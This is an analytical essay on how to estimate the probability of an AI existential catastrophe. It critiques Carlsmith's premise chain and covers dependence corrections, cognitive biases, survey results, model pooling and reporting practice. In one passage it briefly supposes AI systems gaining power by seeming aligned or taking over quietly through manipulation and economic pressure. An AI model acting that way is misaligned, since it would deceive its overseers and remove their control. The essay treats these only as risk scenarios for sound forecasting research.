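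If she does average and gets 10.4%, she should carry the result back to the stages. Otherwise she has a total that her own premises contradict. One way is to leave premises 1, 2 and 6 alone and add the same amount $d$ to the log-odds of the other three, choosing $d$ so that

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \times p_3(d)\,p_4(d)\,p_5(d) = 0.104.$$

The solution is $d = 0.52$, which raises premises 3 and 5 from 40% to about 53% and premise 4 from 65% to about 76%. For the average of 0.8%, $d$ is about $-0.99$, which lowers premises 3 and 5 to about 20% and premise 4 to about 41%.

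The total doesn't determine this answer. Spreading the change over all six premises would need a shift of only about 0.36 in each. A forecaster who thinks her stages are right but leave something out would need no shift, just a leak of 5.6%. Carrying the average back to the stages gives a forecaster numbers she can object to. If she can't believe a 76% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, she has a reason to reject the 10.4%, or at least to put the extra risk somewhere else.

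### Evidence that people overlook what a list leaves out

Psychologists have tested how breaking a problem into parts changes people's probability estimates. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Participants divided every 100 failures among the named categories and a last one, "all other problems". Some saw six named categories, while others saw only three, with instructions warning that the list was probably incomplete. Anyone who noticed the omissions should have added the missing categories' whole share to "all other problems".

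| Participants | Number | Categories removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

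The two groups of students moved only 16% and 28% of the missing share. Most of the rest went to the categories they could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the starting system, ignition and mischief were left out. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share on the diagram where students moved 16%. But the groups are small, and 41% is still less than half.

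A second study is more relevant to catastrophe estimates. People who saw a shortened diagram gave a lower probability of starting failure from *all* causes than people who saw the full one. So a short list can lower a direct estimate too. Someone who has just read Carlsmith's six premises, which describe one route to catastrophe in detail, may think less about other routes. This is another reason to write down the direct estimate first.

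In the experiment, people would have had to give "all other problems" 2.1 to 3.3 times as much as they did to match those who saw the full diagram. If Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points for omitted routes were too small by the same factors, his total would be about 7% to 12%. The analogy is loose, partly because he had thought about omitted routes for much longer than the students answering the questionnaire had. The benchmark is also imperfect, because people who saw the full diagram might have given too much to the categories in front of them. Like the comparison of staged and direct estimates, the experiment shows that people are inconsistent but not which answer is right.

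Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the result. People might fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which causes belong in which category (ambiguity), or reasonably trust that whoever drew the diagram had included the important ones (credibility). They found that availability was the main cause and that ambiguity contributed somewhat. If a forecaster writes her own list of premises, then, the routes to catastrophe that she doesn't think of while writing it probably won't come to mind when she sets the leak term either.

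### How the description of an event changes its probability

In the 1978 experiments, people also gave a category more weight when the diagram showed it as two separate branches. Adding detail without splitting anything had only small effects. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) drew on results of this kind to build a general account in which people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description usually gets a higher probability.

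The theory gives each description an amount of support $s$, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that $A$ is true and not $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Listing the ways $A$ can happen tends to increase $s(A)$, and the same is true of $B$. Suppose, using invented figures, that catastrophe has a support of 1 and survival a support of 9, so a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. Her estimate can change without her learning anything new about AI. If she spells out catastrophe as a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control and some other disaster, and the support for catastrophe doubles, her estimate rises to 18%. If she instead spells out the ways to survive, and the support for survival doubles, it falls to 5%.

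The theory is about splitting an event into alternative ways it could happen, while Carlsmith's premises are requirements that must all hold. But if any requirement fails, catastrophe is avoided, for example because incentives are weak or the response to early accidents is effective. A forecaster who works through six requirements has therefore considered specific ways to avoid catastrophe but not specific ways it could happen, and the theory predicts that her estimate will be too low. It predicts that a forecaster who works from a long list of disasters will estimate too high. The remedy is to list both kinds of possibility, or neither, before giving the direct estimate.

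### Errors in direct estimates

Direct estimates can also be biased, so they shouldn't be the standard that the staged estimate has to meet. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and dramatic examples come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues report that people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. With actual death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated with the number of deaths reported in the newspaper at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for another. Newspapers may follow their readers' concerns as well as shape them, so these correlations don't show whether the coverage or the concerns came first.

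They also give an example from a new technology. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) raised the possibility that altered organisms might escape. They soon regretted it, because the frightening scenarios got the most publicity and people often forgot during the debate that the dangers were hypothetical. Someone making a direct estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe today has read many vivid scenarios, and she can't correct for their effect by looking up a death rate.

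The form of the question can matter even more. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, four groups estimated how deadly various illnesses were. For diabetes, people asked how many of every 100,000 patients die gave an average of 487. People asked how many patients survive for each one who dies gave answers equivalent to 52 deaths per 100,000. A third group, told how many patients had died and asked how many survived, gave the equivalent of 5,666. The true figure was 800. These direct estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. A forecaster can check for this effect by estimating, on another day, the chance of avoiding catastrophe and seeing whether that number and her original estimate add up to 100%.

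### Staged and direct estimates of AI risk

In the published cases where people have given both kinds of number, the direct estimate tends to be higher.

| Source | Staged estimate | Overall estimate | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froolow's 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% | 0.3 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | 5.1% | Above 10% | At least 0.7 |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% | 1.6 |

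Froolow took the rough match between his respondents' overall answers and their products as a sign that they had answered consistently. But the match is only between group figures. Combining each respondent's own product by the geometric mean of odds gave 2.3%, so some respondents' stage estimates must have implied a risk far below 18.7%. Respondents who are inconsistent in opposite directions can also make the group look consistent. The superforecasters' gap has a similar weakness, because 0.2% is a product of medians.

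Carlsmith's case is the most interesting because it is one person's view. His move to above 10% is about what he would have got by averaging his product with a direct estimate of 20%. He published no new premises, so he may have revised his direct judgement, one or more premises, or his allowance for omitted routes. His estimate had already varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, a range of 2.4 in log-odds. A gap of 0.7 between two estimates by the same person doesn't need a special explanation when his estimates vary that much.

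### What surveys of direct estimates show

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

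The wording effect is small in percentage points, but the narrower question got the higher estimate. The median was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10% for the same outcome as a result of humans being *unable to control* AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Random assignment makes it improbable that the group asked about control was already more worried. Support theory suggests that the estimates differed because naming a mechanism helps people imagine the outcome. Rounding probably exaggerates the effect, since many people choose between 5% and 10%, so a slight shift in opinion can double the median.

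The third version asked about the next hundred years and had a median answer of 5%, the same as the general version with no time limit. AI Impacts concludes only that the typical researcher puts the risk over all time at 5% or more. The answers also suggest that respondents pay little attention to the time limit, which makes the answers hard to compare with an estimate for 2070.

Wording had a much larger effect on the survey's answers about timing. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point at which machines could be built to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116.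 A researcher who thinks about tasks will therefore expect Carlsmith's first premise to come true well before 2070, while one who thinks about occupations may doubt that it will. A researcher's direct estimate could change depending on which she has in mind, without her knowing why.

Groups that work on the problem give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question didn't limit the cause to AI. Also, people who believe the risk is high are more likely to work on it and to be invited.

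The next table averages each group's estimate with Carlsmith's 5.1%, giving the two equal weight in log-odds. The averages are not adjusted for differences in date and definition.

| Direct estimate | Median | Average with 5.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.8% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2023 | 1% | 2.3% |
| AI researchers, 2023, two versions of the question | 5% | 5.1% |
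| AI researchers, 2023, loss-of-control version | 10% | 7.2% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | 10.4% |
| Summit respondents, 2026 | 25% | 11.8% |

The answer varies by a factor of about 15 depending on which group is chosen. Agreement with the AI researchers' 5% is also weak support for the staged result, because their question had a different scope and many of them probably spent only a few minutes on it. A forecaster looking for a direct estimate to average with the staged result can find one to support almost any conclusion, so she should choose the group before she sees its number.

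### Giving weight to outside views

Outside views, which are based on the record of similar cases, are a kind of direct estimate. Martin and colleagues' interactive model lets users combine Carlsmith's chain with outside views from five kinds of comparison. One treats advanced AI as a new species, which might displace humans as humans displaced other species. The others concern how often arguments for existential risk have been right, whether this could plausibly be the most important century in history, how accurate futurists' predictions have been, and how often people have correctly predicted that a technology would transform society.

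The new-species argument raises the risk estimate, while the record of failed predictions of doom lowers it. Martin and colleagues give one reason why such predictions fail, which they call sleepwalk bias. A warning usually means "this will happen unless people act", and people who treat it as a forecast forget that others will hear it and act. The Cold War rivals, for example, avoided nuclear war despite their deep hostility. This example is weak evidence for a numerical estimate, because nobody would be around to discuss it if a nuclear war had happened.

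Users of the model set the chain's weight relative to the outside views, so a setting of 3 counts the chain three times as heavily. One of the modellers later discussed the model with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. The fellows thought the default gave the outside views too little weight and recommended a ratio of 1:1. Their reasons included that financial markets weren't behaving as if transformative AI was near and that few people outside the field had examined the arguments closely. Both reasons date from 2023, and investment in AI and outside scrutiny of it have grown greatly since. However, investors are seeking profits, and their behaviour is weak evidence about whether AI can be controlled.

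Suppose the forecaster averages log-odds and her outside view is 1%. Changing the weights on the staged estimate and the outside view from 3:1 to 1:1 lowers the combined estimate from 3.4% to 2.3%. If her outside view is 20%, the same change raises it from 7.4% to 10.4%. Giving the outside view more weight can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the comparison chosen, and choosing it takes the same kind of judgement that the outside view was supposed to replace.

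### Does a second estimate add any information?

A forecaster who makes both estimates has one brain and one body of evidence. If she believes that alignment is easy, both numbers will be low, and averaging them can't reveal her mistake. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the errors in the two estimates have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on the log-odds scale, and a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of

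$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Averaging two estimates cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI risk, but it is probably high when one person makes both estimates and lower when the estimates come from two people who reason differently. Averaging Carlsmith's product with someone else's direct estimate should therefore help more than averaging it with his own.

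The formula covers only errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. Defenders of the direct estimate can reply that a staged estimate has a systematic error because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. The PIBBSS fellows described some routes that fit Carlsmith's premises badly. People might legitimately hand a system more and more power because it seemed aligned, or a system might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage, which neither route needs to cause along the way. The fellows also discussed catastrophes that come from rapid social or technological change, with no power-seeking system at all. A person who gives a direct estimate with such cases in mind has used information that is missing from the product of the stage probabilities.

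This reply is correct, but the fault-tree experiments limit how far it applies. A direct estimate includes only the routes its author thinks of, and someone who has just studied one route in detail may think of few others. A catastrophe without power-seeking systems also falls outside Carlsmith's definition, so including it would change the question he was answering.

Where the reply does succeed, averaging the two estimates is the wrong response. Suppose the forecaster finds that her direct estimate is higher because she was imagining a quiet takeover, which she gives a 5% chance if Carlsmith's chain fails. Adding that route raises his total to 9.9%, whatever her direct estimate was. Averaging would have given her 10.4% if her direct estimate was 20%, and 7.2% if it was 10%, although the route is the same in both cases.

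## What happens when the corrections are combined

The table shows how far each method moves Carlsmith's 5.1% when a forecaster applies it alone. All the results are illustrative.

| Method | Result | Direction | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate dependence on the THERP scale, premises 4 and 5 | 6.7% | Up | He hardly updated on the earlier premises |
| Common factor for premises 3 to 5 | 10.4% | Up | His figures for them are marginal, and hard and easy worlds differ widely |
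| Leak term of 2% | 7.0% | Up | The size of the leak |
| Separate ranges, mean | 4.8% | Down | The ranges are centred on his figures in log-odds |
| Separate ranges, median | 3.0% | Down | The median is the right summary |
| One shared range, mean | 13.2% | Up | All six figures are too high or too low together |
| 28% chance that the argument is unsound | 3.8% or 9.3% | Either | The risk in that case is 0.5% or 20% |
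| Race between catastrophe and alignment | 3.4% | Down | He hadn't already allowed for researchers succeeding in time |
| Three models, linear pooling | 12.6% | Up | One model has a 50% risk and a weight of 0.2 |
| Three models, log-odds pooling | 3.0% | Down | The sceptical model's risk is as low as 0.12% |
| Premises 1 and 2 set to 100% | 9.9% | Up | The other four keep their 2021 values |
| Average with a direct estimate of 20% | 10.4% | Up | The choice of direct estimate |
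| Average with a direct estimate of 0.12% | 0.8% | Down | The choice of direct estimate |

The two results of 10.4% match by coincidence.

Published movements are fewer, and only the first three start from Carlsmith's own estimate.

| Published movement | Start | Result | Direction | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's allowance for omitted routes | 5% | 6% to 7% | Up | His judgement |
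| Carlsmith's revision of May 2022 | 5% | Above 10% | Up | He didn't say |
| Martin and colleagues' wider ranges | 5% | 0.75% | Down | Reporting the median |
| Froolow's survey simulation | 18.7% | 1.6% | Down | Averaging by the geometric mean of odds |
| Froolow's race | 9.8% | 6.7% | Down | Alignment or another disaster can come first |
| Grossi's overlapping layers | 6.25% | 9.4% | Up | Half of oversight fails along with alignment |
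| Superforecasters' overall judgement | 0.2% | 1% | Up | It replaces a product of medians |

### One calculation with three corrections

Suppose a forecaster accepts the common factor, the three-model mixture and an average with a direct estimate. The common factor raises the chain to 10.4%, which replaces 5.1% as the risk under Carlsmith's model. The weights and the other two risks stay the same, so linear pooling gives

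$$0.5 \times 10.4\% + 0.3 \times 0.12\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 15.2\%.$$

Under log-odds pooling, the chain's log-odds are now $-2.15$, and

$$0.5 \times (-2.15) + 0.3 \times (-6.72) + 0.2 \times 0 = -3.09,$$

which converts to 4.3%. Finally, she gives the total and the direct estimate equal weight in log-odds. For the linear total of 15.2%, whose log-odds are $-1.72$, the two possible averages are

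$$\frac{-1.72 - 1.39}{2} = -1.55 \;\rightarrow\; 17.5\%, \qquad \frac{-1.72 - 6.72}{2} = -4.22 \;\rightarrow\; 1.4\%.$$

| Step | Linear pooling of the models | Log-odds pooling of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| With the common factor | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| In the three-model mixture | 15.2% | 4.3% |
| Averaged with a direct estimate of 20% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Averaged with a direct estimate of 0.12% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

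The highest final figure is about 24 times the lowest, mostly because of the direct estimate. Replacing a direct estimate of 20% with one of 0.12% divides the linear result by 12, while changing the pooling rule for the models only about halves it. The rule for the last step also matters, since an ordinary average would give 17.6% with the higher direct estimate and 7.7% with the lower one. A forecaster who plans to average her result with somebody's direct estimate should therefore put more work into justifying that choice than into refining her network.

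She also has to average the sceptics' 0.12% with the mixture, because the sceptics were judging the total risk. This gives 1.4%. If she instead averaged it with the chain before building the mixture, the chain would fall to 1.2% and the final estimate would be 10.6%.

### Why the effects don't multiply

Alone, the common factor multiplies the 5.1% estimate by 2.02, and the linear mixture multiplies it by 2.45. Using both corrections, she gets 15.2%, well below the 25.5% that applying both multipliers would give. The common factor adds 5.3 percentage points to the chain's estimate, but the chain has only half the weight in the mixture, so the total rises by 2.6 points. The other two models contribute 10.0 points with or without the common factor.

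The last step, averaging with 20%, shrinks the effect of the common factor again. Without that factor, the mixture is 12.6% and the final average is 16.0%. So if Carlsmith conditioned properly and the common factor shouldn't be there, the final 17.5% is only 1.5 points too high.

Log-odds pooling dampens the correction differently. The common factor raises the chain's log-odds by 0.76, and half of that increase carries over to the pooled log-odds, raising the pooled probability from 3.0% to 4.3%.

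The weights determine how much a correction is diluted. With a weight of 0.9 on the chain and 0.1 on the sceptical model, the common factor would raise the linear mixture from 4.6% to 9.4%, so nearly all of the doubling would remain. Within the chain, the effects of corrections multiply if they act on separate premises. Setting premises 1 and 2 to 100% multiplies the chain's estimate by 1.92, and including the common factor as well brings it to 20.0%.

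### Overlaps that count one doubt twice

Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, set out rules for the European Food Safety Authority. When assessors reach an overall judgement after quantifying some of the parts, they add only "additional uncertainties", those not already quantified. Murray and colleagues have a similar rule for building an AI risk model, which is to leave out any step that would fail for the same reasons as an earlier one. Both rules apply to corrections as well as to premises.

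A forecaster can average a direct estimate that already reflects dependence with a chain that reflects it too, since both are meant to estimate the same risk. But if she averages first and corrects afterwards, she counts dependence twice. Averaging the uncorrected chain's 5.1% with a direct estimate of 20% in log odds gives 10.4%, and multiplying that by 2.02 for the common factor gives 21.1%, which is higher than the direct estimate. She should correct the chain first and only then compare it with the direct estimate. If she used the direct estimate to decide how far apart the hard and easy worlds are, she shouldn't average the two at all, because the chain will agree with it by construction.

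A leak term can count the same route to catastrophe as a rival model. Suppose she gives weight to the 50% model partly because AI might take over quietly, without causing the trillion dollars of damage that premise 4 requires. If she also adds a 2% leak to the chain for quiet takeovers, she counts them twice, and the linear mixture rises from 15.2% to 16.1%. That error is small, but a leak of 15.7%, which would lift Carlsmith's original chain to 20%, would raise the mixture to 22.3%. Each route should be counted only once. Inside the mixture, the chain's leak should cover only catastrophes that could happen in worlds where Carlsmith's general picture is right but his list is incomplete. A catch-all model needs the same care, because it can easily repeat what the leak already covers.

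Ranges and common factors often describe the same uncertainty. Giving premise 3 a probability of 70% in hard worlds and 10% in easy ones already spreads it widely around 40%. If the forecaster then applies the shared range from the first table to all six premises, the chain's probability rises from 10.4% to 14.6%. That increase is justified only if the range represents uncertainty about something other than the difficulty of control. To check, she can imagine being told that the world is hard and ask how unsure she would still be about premise 3. Only that remaining uncertainty belongs in the range. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* gives related advice, recommending that people who collect experts' estimates of two quantities ask for the second conditional on the first if the two are probably correlated.

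The final average of 1.4% counts the same eleven people twice, because both the sceptical model's 0.12% and the lower direct estimate come from them. Dropping the sceptical model and rescaling the other two weights raises the mixture to 21.7% and the final average to 1.8%.

The other overlap is between hard worlds and the 50% model, which both reflect the worry that advanced AI may be very difficult to control. Suppose the forecaster puts the overall chance of a hard world at 50%, and the 50% model is right only in hard worlds. The chance of a hard world under each of the other two models must then be 37.5%, because $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.375 = 0.5$. This lowers the chain from 10.4% to 7.9% and the linear mixture from 15.2% to 14.0%. Neither overlap changes the result much here, but each would change it more if the model involved had a larger weight.

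### An order of work

Benford and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to combine the parts of an assessment, ideally with a diagram. They also recommend treating the largest uncertainties separately, combining them by calculation where possible, and leaving the smaller ones for the overall judgement. For a staged estimate of AI catastrophe, that suggests the following order:

1. Define the event and the date, write down a direct estimate, and choose the rival models and pooling rules before calculating anything.
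2. Check whether each premise's probability is conditional on all the earlier ones. If it is, and the reasons given for it still hold when the earlier premises are true, skip the correction for dependence.
3. Otherwise, add the common factor. Then add ranges and a leak for whatever it doesn't cover.
4. Put the corrected chain into the mixture and remove any route that appears twice.
5. Compare the total with the direct estimate, and look for an explanation of the gap before averaging.
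6. Go back to the assumption that moved the total most and try other values for it.

Choosing the pooling rule early matters because a forecaster who has seen both 15.2% and 4.3% may find reasons to prefer the one she expected. Step 2 comes before any modelling because it can make most of the later work unnecessary. It may also be the hardest step to settle, as it was in Harms's dispute with Bentham's Bulldog.

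The food safety guidance was written for questions such as how much of a chemical people eat, where assessors can often measure at least some of the parts. Its advice on dependence assumes that assessors can estimate the dependence from data or expert judgement. Where they can't, Benford and colleagues suggest bounds that hold for every possible dependence, but they acknowledge that these are often wide. For Carlsmith's premises, such bounds ran from 0% to 40%. The guidance's advice on keeping track of what has already been counted needs no data, though, and it also works well for estimates of AI catastrophe.

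### What to report

EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, a short summary of the agency's guidance, asks assessors to list the sources of uncertainty and explain how they evaluated and combined them. Adapted to a staged estimate, the list would be:

- the event, the date, and what each probability is conditional on;
- the probability of every premise, with the reasons and evidence for it;
- the direct estimate, who made it, and whether they had already seen the product;
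- the total before and after each correction, in the order applied, and the assumption behind it;
- the risk and weight of each rival model, and the pooling rule;
- every forecaster's own answers, if there was more than one;
- any doubts that the number leaves out.

The superforecasters' work on Carlsmith's report shows why the first item matters. Their probabilities for his premises multiply to 0.2%, while their stated total is 1%, both by 2070. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the 6% adds only 2.4 percentage points to an unconditional estimate. Without these details, the 0.2% could make the group look unconcerned and the 6% could make it look fairly worried.

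The same project is a good model for the third and sixth items. Its survey asked forecasters whether the product of their stage estimates differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith published the individual forecasts and described his changes to the data, such as averaging two answers from a forecaster who had used two definitions of strategic awareness. Readers can therefore redo the analysis without relying on the medians. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes a study of genetically modified crops whose authors later published the experts' results separately, because they considered the experts' disagreement one of their main findings.

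Giving reasons for each probability lets a reviewer look for errors that can't be found from a final figure of 17.5% alone. In one test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with their rationales, and gave the full set to a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents, so errors in an estimate of human disempowerment will probably be harder to spot.

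A medical review, *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, also checks whether studies report conflicts of interest. The same check would be a sensible addition here, since many people who estimate AI risk work for AI companies or for organisations that campaign about the danger.

Jackson and colleagues argue that disagreement between rival models is itself useful because it shows which structural assumptions matter most. Publishing only the pooled 15.2% hides that the three models give 10.4%, 0.12% and 50%. Jackson and colleagues also suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, so that modellers know what to revise after an important event. After a new accident, for example, they might revise premise 4 and the model weights but not premise 6.

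Benford and colleagues have a strict rule for the last item on the list. If assessors leave a doubt out of their number because they can't quantify it, they may not call it "minor" or "unlikely" in the text. Anyone who can describe a doubt that way knows enough to include a rough estimate of it. An author who writes that omitted routes to catastrophe are probably negligible has in effect chosen a leak term close to zero, and should put that figure in the calculation so readers can dispute it.
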